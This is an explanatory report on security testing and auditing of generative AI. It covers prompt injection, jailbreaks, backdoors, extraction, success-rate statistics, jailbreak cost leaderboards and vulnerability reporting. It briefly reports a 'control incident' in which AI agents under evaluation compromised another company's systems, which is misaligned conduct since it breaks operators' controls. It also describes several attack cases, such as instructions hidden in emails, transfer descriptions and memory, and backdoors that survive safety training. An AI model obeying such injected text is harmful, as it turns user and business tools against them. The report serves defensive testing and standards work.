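# Security Testing and Auditing of Generative AI, and Whether Sandboxes Can Set the Standards

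## What there is to test, and the vocabulary of testing, audits and standards

Security testing of generative AI means deliberately attacking an AI system, or having it attempt attacks, and recording the result. These systems produce text, code, images or actions, and businesses use them to answer customers, write software and move money. Developers test their own models before release. Outside researchers also look for flaws, sometimes for a reward, and a few governments run their own evaluations. An audit is broader than a test, because an independent party checks a developer's systems, practices and claims against stated criteria. In older industries, published standards connect testing and auditing, so that two laboratories testing the same product should get the same result and a buyer can rely on the certificate. Generative AI has no settled system of this kind. Sandboxes are one possible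 source, though people in this field use the word "sandbox" for three different things.

### The parts of a generative AI system

An agent is a generative AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. For example, an online shop might put an agent in charge of its customer email. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the complaint with the shop's refund policy, writes back and, if the policy allows it, sends the refund.

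Its core is a language model, which extends a stretch of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The shop almost certainly rents this model from a developer rather than training its own. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. So the shop knows little about how its model came to behave as it does.

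The shop gives the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language, such as a rule never to refund more than the purchase price. Software around the model then fetches whatever the case needs (the email, the order record, the policy page) and adds it to the same text. The model's output can trigger tools that search orders, send mail or pay refunds. Permissions on those tools determine whose orders the agent may open and how much it may pay out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, describes agents in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

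### Where the attacks enter

Anyone can email the shop, so the easiest way to attack its agent is prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the user's. A complaint about a lamp might include a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells the agent to refund ten other orders to a new account. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, describes the fault as the agent acting on text that has no authority to instruct it. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker types into the system as its user.

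*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a personalised phishing message. That account comes from a firm that sells protection against such attacks, but criminals have tried similar ones. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The closest case to the refund agent is a 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity. Its researchers built a replica of a consultancy's customer-service agent, connected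 it to a test database and, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, got whole customer records out of it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker is the user, who might open a chat with the shop's agent and coax it into writing malware. The shop loses little beyond its reputation and some computing costs. The malware harms whoever receives it, and the model developer is mostly responsible for the safeguard that failed.

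In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data that a developer will train on, long before the shop signs a contract. Some published training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and swap in new content. The resulting model may behave normally until a particular trigger word appears. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive both later fine-tuning and extra safety training. To find one by testing the finished agent, the shop would have to guess the trigger.

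Extraction attacks take information out of a system. The shop would worry about its customer records and system prompt, while the developer would worry about the model itself and the text it has memorised from training. Certain models output email addresses at rates above 8 percent, sometimes attached to the wrong person. An attacker who wants to copy a model usually sends it many queries and builds another that behaves similarly, since earlier research cited in the NIST taxonomy found exact extraction impossible.

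One attack may pass through several of these parts. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) distinguishes a context boundary, between trusted instructions and outside material, from an execution boundary, between producing text and acting on the world. The malicious email crosses the context boundary when the model treats it as an instruction. The attack reaches the execution boundary when the refund tool runs and moves the money, and by then the permissions matter more than the model. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month of attacks on two workplace assistants in live use. These assistants acted through service accounts that had more permissions than the people making the requests.

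### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A programmer tests ordinary software by giving it a known input and comparing the output with the expected one. If they differ, the programmer looks for the faulty line, changes it and runs the tests again. Generative AI disrupts every part of this routine.

The same email can produce a refusal one day and a refund the next, because models usually choose each token partly at random. The wording of a prompt also affects the result, often more than one would expect. After the 2023 US executive order on AI, Apollo Research, a start-up that evaluates AI models, advised NIST that testers should rerun experiments and average over several phrasings of the same prompt. If a malicious email succeeds once in a hundred tries, a tester who sends it twenty times has about a four-in-five chance of never seeing it succeed. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026)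 notes that an agent's planning is a matter of chance but its execution has concrete effects, which here could mean a refund wrongly paid.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Web developers met a similar flaw in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the database executes them. They largely solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate so that the database can never treat them as a command. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no separate slot for data. The instructions, the order record and the stranger's email all arrive as tokens, and the model predicts the next one. The article therefore treats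 the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and says that prompt injection will probably never have a complete fix.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several US universities and elsewhere, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Nobody has proved this, though attackers have been evading model-based defences since the days of image classifiers.

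The same paper shows why there may be no line of code to correct after a failed test. It analyses eleven real attacks on agents and, by its count, each broke at least two established security principles. In one case, a malicious document or website planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory feature, after which the Mac app sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. The attack used the app's ability to read documents, remember things and contact outside servers, all of which were features.

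Repairs are unreliable for related reasons. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researcher's own account of the customer-service demonstration, records an $8,000 bounty and lists the flaw as fixed, explaining that the injection the team used no longer works. A differently worded injection might still work, and David C warns that attackers have endless ways to rephrase. A stricter filter can also block legitimate requests. An agent that ignores every instruction in an email cannot act on a customer's request to "please cancel the second lamp".

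Both *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and the National Cyber Security Centre's article put more trust in limits outside the model. David C relays the rule that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid the refund agent, whose job is to pay out on a stranger's email. The shop can come close to following it by having ordinary code check that the order exists, that the amount does not exceed the price and that the money returns to the card used to pay. An attacker might still get an undeserved refund on a lamp, but could not collect other people's refunds. A test of the model alone would miss these checks, so Apollo Research wants evaluators to test the whole system, with every tool it could realistically have.

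### Attacks on a system and attacks by a system

In all of this except the jailbreak, the refund agent or its owner is the victim. Security testing also covers whether a system can attack others. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two cases from that year. In February, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign against poorly protected devices. In June, investigators described attackers who had used AI agents to test malicious code against security products to make the code harder to detect.

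Testers measure a model's attack capability by how much it helps an attacker or how far it gets alone. You can infer little about how easily a model can be hijacked from how capable it is at attacking, or the other way round. A model that never follows instructions injected into an email might be excellent at breaking into networks, and a weak model might be easy to hijack.

NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" when an AI agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's controls, and neither the operator nor an adversary told it to take them. The best-known example is from 2026, when OpenAI agents under internal evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

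Both questions can also apply to the same system. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, found customer-service chatbots that would send a phishing email to a third party from the trusted address of the company using them, because they did not properly check who was asking. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in bounties from a few weekends of testing chatbots, without running an automated scanner.

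### From a test method to a certificate

The vocabulary for checking products is older than AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines the terms used by the two main international standards bodies, grew out of the certification of manufactured goods, so an electric kettle is a reasonable first example.

A standard is an agreed document that states requirements or a test method. One for the kettle might require that the handle stay below a certain temperature while the water boils, and specify how much water to use, where to put the sensor and how long to wait before measuring. Testing, in ISO/IEC usage, means determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. For the kettle, the laboratory measures the handle's temperature and records it. In an audit, auditors gather information and judge objectively how far the thing meets requirements, which they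 must have before starting. They can examine a product, a process or a management system, such as the way the factory checks its parts.

Certification is a third party's statement that the kettle meets the requirements. The same statement from the manufacturer is called a declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

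In a mature industry these pieces form a chain. A committee agrees the standard. A scheme owner, perhaps a trade association or a public authority, sets out which kettles the scheme covers and how to assess them. Someone picks the samples and a laboratory tests them. The laboratory is often accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 and the product certifier to ISO/IEC 17065, as ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* describes for the United States. The certifier reviews whether the testing was adequate, decides whether the evidence is enough and, if so, issues the certificate. Assessors then repeat some of the work at intervals, which is called surveillance, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the kettles get worse.

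ISO/IEC classify checks by who does them. Work by the maker is first-party, including work by an outside consultant whom the maker controls. An AI developer that hires a red team (people or programs that play the attacker and adapt to what they find) and controls its work has therefore done a first-party test. Second parties have a user's interest in the product, and their examples include buyers and regulators protecting the public. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

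AI researchers more often speak of evaluation, which Apollo Research defines as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". Even a thorough evaluation may have no pass mark. According to Apollo, red teaming can show that a system is able to do something without showing how often it would, while a benchmark estimates how often. Apollo uses "auditing" more loosely than ISO/IEC does, to cover a range of practices that includes evaluations and governance checks.

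The steps used to certify the kettle are harder to apply to the refund agent, starting with the standard. "Resists prompt injection" is a requirement only when two laboratories can follow the same procedure to the same result, and that procedure has to hold up against attackers who adapt to it. Sampling is also harder, because one kettle can represent thousands from the same production line, whereas the developer may replace the model behind the agent next month. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026). That approach would shift much of the assurance from the certificate to what ISO/IEC calls surveillance.

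People who look to a sandbox for the missing procedure may mean any of three things. Security engineers mean an isolated test environment, in which computers and networks are cut off or restricted so that the system being tested cannot affect anything outside. In European law, a regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The third is Singapore's assurance sandbox, which pairs companies deploying AI with specialist testers and publishes what they learn.

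## Measuring how well a system resists attack

Suppose the online shop hires a laboratory to attack its refund agent, and the laboratory reports that 2 percent of its malicious emails produced an undeserved refund. A second laboratory tests the same agent with the same kind of email and reports a 64 percent success rate. Both figures can be right, because the first laboratory counted single emails, while the second sent emails in batches of fifty and counted a batch as a success if any email in it worked.

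Each figure is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Researchers routinely use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a defence works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many such comparisons are unsound. It says that jailbreak studies often do the equivalent of comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

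### Five choices behind one number

Before running a security test, the tester has to define the attacker's goal, the attacker's access to the system, the budget, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. Changing any of these can change the score a great deal.

Attackers can achieve some goals much more easily than others. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff tried to hijack an agent into five different tasks and succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. They often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, but succeeded much less often in getting it to steal the user's files. The difficulty of jailbreaking also depends on the goal. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute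 (UK AISI), said it took five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break those against other harmful content.

Access covers what the attacker can see and know. An attacker might see the model's internal workings, its output with the probabilities behind each word, or only the text that any customer sees. Knowledge of the defence also matters. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past one defence 76 percent of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95 percent of the time once their attacking program had the details.

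An attacker's budget includes money, computing power and skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack other AI models in 100 simulated scenarios. With 150 queries per scenario, three weaker Gemini models never hijacked Gemini 4 Argon, but Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. With up to 320 queries, it succeeded in 34. The same model therefore resisted attack in anywhere from 66 to 100 percent of scenarios, depending on which model attacked and how many queries it was allowed. The team had switched off Google's external defences, so the figures describe the model rather than the product customers use.

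A measured success rate can depend as much on how successes are counted as on the attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts a lenient rule, which counts an attack as successful if at least one attempt works, with a strict rule, which requires every attempt to work. If an attack has an even chance each time, five attempts give a 97 percent success rate under the lenient rule and 3 percent under the strict one. The lenient rule suits the shop, which loses money the first time an email works, but someone who wants a jailbreak they can rely on every day would care more about the strict one.

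### Repeated attempts and the cost to break

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each email has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that fifty emails all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. An attacker who sends fifty emails therefore gets at least one refund about 64 percent of the time, which is the rival laboratory's figure.

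The same formula limits what a tester can conclude from a clean result. Suppose 300 emails all fail. If the true success rate were 1 percent, 300 straight failures would still happen about 5 percent of the time, so at 95 percent confidence the tester cannot rule out a rate just under 1 percent. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. Lowering that limit to one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

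The expected cost of a successful attack is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. At ten cents an email and a 2 percent success rate, a fraudulent refund costs $5 on average. After 300 failures, which cost $30, the tester can put the expected cost at $10 or more. This lower bound is always about a third of what the tester spent, so a tester who finds nothing can raise it by testing more.

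This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts don't affect one another. An average success rate of 2 percent might mean that each of a hundred kinds of fraudulent request works 2 percent of the time, in which case about 64 of them would succeed at least once in fifty attempts each. It might also mean that two kinds always work and the other 98 never do, in which case fifty attempts at each would still produce successes for only two kinds.

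When CAISI staff tried each of five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than the average suggested.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the probability of success varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for modelling probabilities. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The value of α is estimated from the data, and a low value means that many requests are very hard to break.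 With α at 0.4, ten times as many attempts would leave about 40 percent of the unbroken requests still unbroken. Using data from 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as attempts increase, as when one method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

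The method still treats repeated attempts at the same request as independent. Real attackers learn from failures, so their later attempts improve. Defenders also react. The shop, for example, might block a sender after ten suspicious emails. A test that ignores both could overestimate or underestimate how well the system resists attack.

### What it cost to break four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts prices on jailbreaks for four companies' flagship models of July 2026. The team, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. It generated 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks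 that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed again were tested on the full set of 72.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at average costs of $58 and $278 respectively. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal in at least one domain for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Test conditions were nearly identical, though the two models that resisted every attack started at a lower reasoning setting, which should, if anything, have made them easier to break.

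The headline prices are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. This is a slightly odd measure, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a single attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, correcting for near-duplicates. They estimated this both for an attacker who first screens each attack on a few requests and for one who runs the full confirmation test on every attack.

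| Model | Average per jailbreak found | One attacker, with screening | One attacker, without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, over $14,000 | None found, over $14,000 | None found, over $14,000 |

The ranges show how costs vary across domains, excluding biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak to price. The single-attacker estimates put the cost of breaking Gemini above $300 in every domain, so "under $300" is true only of the average. The models' ranking stays the same throughout and is probably more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

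The $14,000 figure is a lower bound from the rule of three. Grok and Gemini get the same bound on biology as the two strongest models get in every area, so the figure reflects how far the team searched more than how good a particular safeguard is. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Errors by the automated judge also affect the counts. Human reviewers checked 600 responses and found that the judge had missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of harmless responses. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent bar. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. There is less reason to worry about the strongest models, because the reviewers also read 200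 randomly chosen responses from two earlier Claude and GPT models and, after a second look, found no jailbreaks.

A bigger limitation is that the study used only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. They consider these particularly effective against well-defended models but too resource-intensive to run at this scale.

### Fixed attacks, human attackers and programs that adapt

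A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that the tester runs unchanged against every system. The test takes few resources to run, and others can repeat it. AgentDojo, the most popular set for agents, gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as a bank or an office, and plants malicious instructions in the data the agent reads.

In January 2025, CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three simulated settings. The whole increase came from better attacks, since the model was the same throughout.

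In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did something similar to twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks fitted to each defence, the group achieved success rates above 90 percent against most of them. Against one defence, the rate rose from 2 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96 percent. The group assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to test whether the defences could fail rather than how much effort that would take. Their numbers are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal would achieve, and they warn against using them to compare defences.

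Humans did better than programs in that study. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. The human result combines the attempts of more than 500 people.

Large competitions have the same difficulty with counting. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. With that many attempts, how often each model failed is more useful to know than whether it ever did, and the failure rates differed sharply. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round, so a tester with a limited budget would probably do best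 to develop attacks against the most robust model available.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well a system resists human red teaming by how long the attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies gives a similar ratio, with the time rising from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

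Once a competition ends, its attacks become another fixed set. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from a public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their adaptive attacker still hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios, and the three open-weight models they tested in 99 percent. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. Using harmless goals isolates whether a model follows a stranger's instructions, but a model might resist more often when the instruction is obviously harmful.

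Other studies from 2026 mostly support the 2025 result, although the size of the effect varies. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models with an attacker that saw only whether each attack had worked. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack let through 28 percent of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71 percent against the same filter, but their attacker could also see the filter's confidence score. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against defences that did well on fixed attacks. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, which weakens the comparison.

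*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to extract secrets from a model, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each response before sending it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, the leak rate for similar attacks is below about 1 in 5,000. That estimate assumes the attacks were independent, which successive attacks by one program hardly are.

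Ma and colleagues also found that some defences that restrict what an agent may do kept working, which is consistent with the argument for placing limits outside the model. But their attacker had a small budget and didn't know which defence it faced. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the attacker knows the policy and optimises against it, and leaves open whether this type of defence would hold.

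An attack can also fail because it was poorly designed. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method meant to resist prompt injection, and an adaptive attack on it failed. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, because the attacking program never received a useful signal to learn from, and it claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

### Statistical models of test results

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers how to analyse test results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains its central distinction, which is between benchmark accuracy, or how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be almost equal, but generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because the benchmark's questions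 are only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ beyond it is weak.

NIST suggests analysing such results with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In these models, roughly, the odds of a correct answer depend on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, which varies at random between questions. When NIST tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, it gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The added precision depends on further assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to state and, where possible, check.

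The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. A security tester would want to know this difference too. Suppose malicious emails fool the refund agent half the time. If the same emails always succeed, the shop can study them, but if every email works half the time, any attacker who keeps trying will get through.

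The method has a limit when applied to security, though, because generalized accuracy assumes that the questions represent some larger population, whereas an attacker looks for the one attack that works best. A margin of error around CAISI's 11 percent would have described other attacks of the same kind, so it would not have helped anyone predict the 81 percent.

### Whether a public benchmark can be a security standard

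A fixed public benchmark has advantages as a standard. Any laboratory can run the same attacks and should get nearly the same result, and certifying a product such as a kettle depends on that consistency. FAR.AI's fixed attacks separated strong safeguards from weak ones by a factor of more than a hundred, and a model that fails such a test clearly has a problem.

A pass is much harder to interpret than a failure. Developers can train on a public benchmark or block its exact wording. Timm and colleagues reworked published jailbreaks before using them because they expected that companies had already patched the widely shared versions. Public tests also stop distinguishing between models. Stanford AIMS Lab lists *JailbreakBench* as saturated, and Kurakin and colleagues say that fixed prompt injection attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025. A certificate based on those attacks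 would have gone to models that better attackers could still hijack.

Keeping the test secret solves part of this, because developers can't memorise hidden questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST is running a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with a small number of tasks. But a hidden set of attacks is still fixed, and outsiders would have to trust whoever keeps it.

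Another option is to standardise the attacker instead of the attacks. The standard would name an attacking program and specify its goal, access, number of queries and counting rule, and the program would adapt to each system it tested. However, laboratories would need the same program, and most researchers don't release theirs for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible public attacker, and it broke 2 of 80 scenarios when they tried it on an older Gemini model with its external defences on. A variant of their own attacker broke 6. The program would also need replacing regularly as models improve, which would make new certificates hard to compare with old ones.

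In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". For now, an accurate certificate for Gemini 4 Argon would have to read something like "resisted 87 of 100 simulated hijackings, at 150 queries each, by the strongest attacker available in November 2026". A buyer could use that certificate if someone repeated the test when a stronger attacker came out.

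## Finding and reporting vulnerabilities in AI models

Someone who finds an email that makes the refund agent pay a stranger has to report it to someone who can stop the attack. Researchers and companies have spent decades working out how to do this for ordinary software. Their system starts from the idea of a vulnerability. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international scheme that numbers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability.

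AI researchers often use the broader word "flaw", which also covers bad behaviour that occurs without an attack. If the refund agent rejects complaints more often when they are written in broken English, it has a flaw but not a vulnerability. An incident is an event, such as a thief sending the email and collecting the money. A vulnerability may lead to many incidents or none, and an incident can happen without an attacker, such as when an agent misreads the refund policy. Some laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, while people who find vulnerabilities mostly follow custom when reporting them.

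### Three cases for the software system

The finder of a vulnerability customarily sends the vendor a private report with steps to reproduce the problem. The vendor confirms the problem and writes a patch, while the finder keeps it private for an agreed period called an embargo. The embargo usually lasts 90 days, or until about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). An organisation authorised by the CVE Program, often the vendor itself, assigns the vulnerability a number so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. Its severity is scored from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The vendor then publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and the fix.

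A bug in an AI library fits this procedure well. Amazon publishes a package of tools for agents, one of which was supposed to ask a human before running code. In versions before 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could bypass that step, according to an entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a European vulnerability database. Amazon assigned the vulnerability its number and told users to upgrade. Although the attack came through a prompt, the fault was in ordinary code, so a single vendor could fix it with a patch.

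It is less clear who should fix the problem with the refund agent. The shop could cap refunds, the maker of the agent software could require approval for large ones, and the model's developer could train the model to ignore instructions from strangers more often. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group thought most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that when an attack recovers training data, the model is behaving as expected, so the protection belongs in the system around it. Under either view, the report would go to the shop or the maker of the agent software.

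A CVE number would help if the supplier had sold the same agent to hundreds of shops, because each could check whether it had an affected version. Prompt injection now has its own category in the standard list of software weaknesses, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 vulnerabilities under it in its *Common Weakness Enumeration*. One entry, for the software development platform GitLab, names the versions that need upgrading. A CVE number would be of little use if the shop had built its own agent, because nobody else would have a version to check.

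Whether a patch has fixed a vulnerability is also partly subjective. A check on where the money goes would stop the theft, but the model would be as easy to fool as before.

The severity score depends on two awkward judgements. Under CVSS version 3.1, an attack scores 7.5 if anyone can carry it out over the internet, with no account and no help from the victim, and it seriously damages integrity (here, the shop's payments). If the scorer treats the model's randomness as a condition outside the attacker's control, the score drops to 5.9. If the refunds are small enough for the damage to count as "low", the two scores become 5.3 and 3.7. The formula doesn't include how often the email works, although the shop would probably want to know that first.

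A jailbreak that works one time in fifty on four companies' models fits the CVE system worst. Under the CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rules don't mention jailbreaks, but a safeguard that stops 49 attempts in 50 fits that description. A finder could argue that the jailbreak violates a security policy, which the CVE definition also covers. The finder could also argue that the safeguard is "fundamentally ineffective", which is an exception to the rule, but that argument looks weak when the jailbreak works only one time in fifty.

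The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) can give an unreasonable score when a user persuades a chatbot to write malware. The user hasn't read the developer's private data, altered its systems or slowed them down. A scorer who applied CVSS literally would therefore rate the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "none", and the formula would give 0, however much damage the malware later did.

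The developer may also fail to reproduce the jailbreak. If it works in 2 percent of attempts, someone who tries it ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing and might reasonably close the report. They would need 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Confirming a fix takes about as many failures in a row, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

Finally, no single vendor can fix this jailbreak in all four models. When several products contain the same faulty library, its maintainers fix it once and everyone else updates, but separately trained models have no shared part to repair. Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities are to consider whether problems are "independently fixable" when deciding how many vulnerabilities there are. By that test, this jailbreak would be four vulnerabilities with four vendors, if it counted as a vulnerability at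 all, and it would be up to the finder to tell each vendor.

Two other catalogues accept more than CVE does. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, takes reports of security, ethical and performance failures at different stages of AI development. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The jailbreak could therefore go into AVID, and the method behind it into ATLAS. An entry in either lacks the standing of a CVE number, which companies' security tools routinely look up. *No CVE, No Problem*, by Zafran, a company that sells such tools, argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack similar identifiers.

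### Flaw reports, safe harbours and bounties

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a reporting system designed for AI flaws instead of software bugs. Its first part is a standard report form. The finder would record the system and version, the time, what they did and which policy the behaviour violates, and would label how severe the flaw is, who it affects and how common it is. The form could therefore record a result such as "one success in fifty, over 500 attempts". Researchers would also follow shared rules of engagement, which limit the harm they may do while testing.

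The second part is a disclosure programme at each developer of general-purpose AI that accepts reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws and gives researchers legal protection. The third is shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone affected by the flaw. The finder of the jailbreak would file one report, and a coordinating body would send it to all four developers and perhaps to businesses that build on their models. This infrastructure would help most with the jailbreak, while the shop with the refund agent would benefit more from the form. All three parts would add little to the handling of the library bug.

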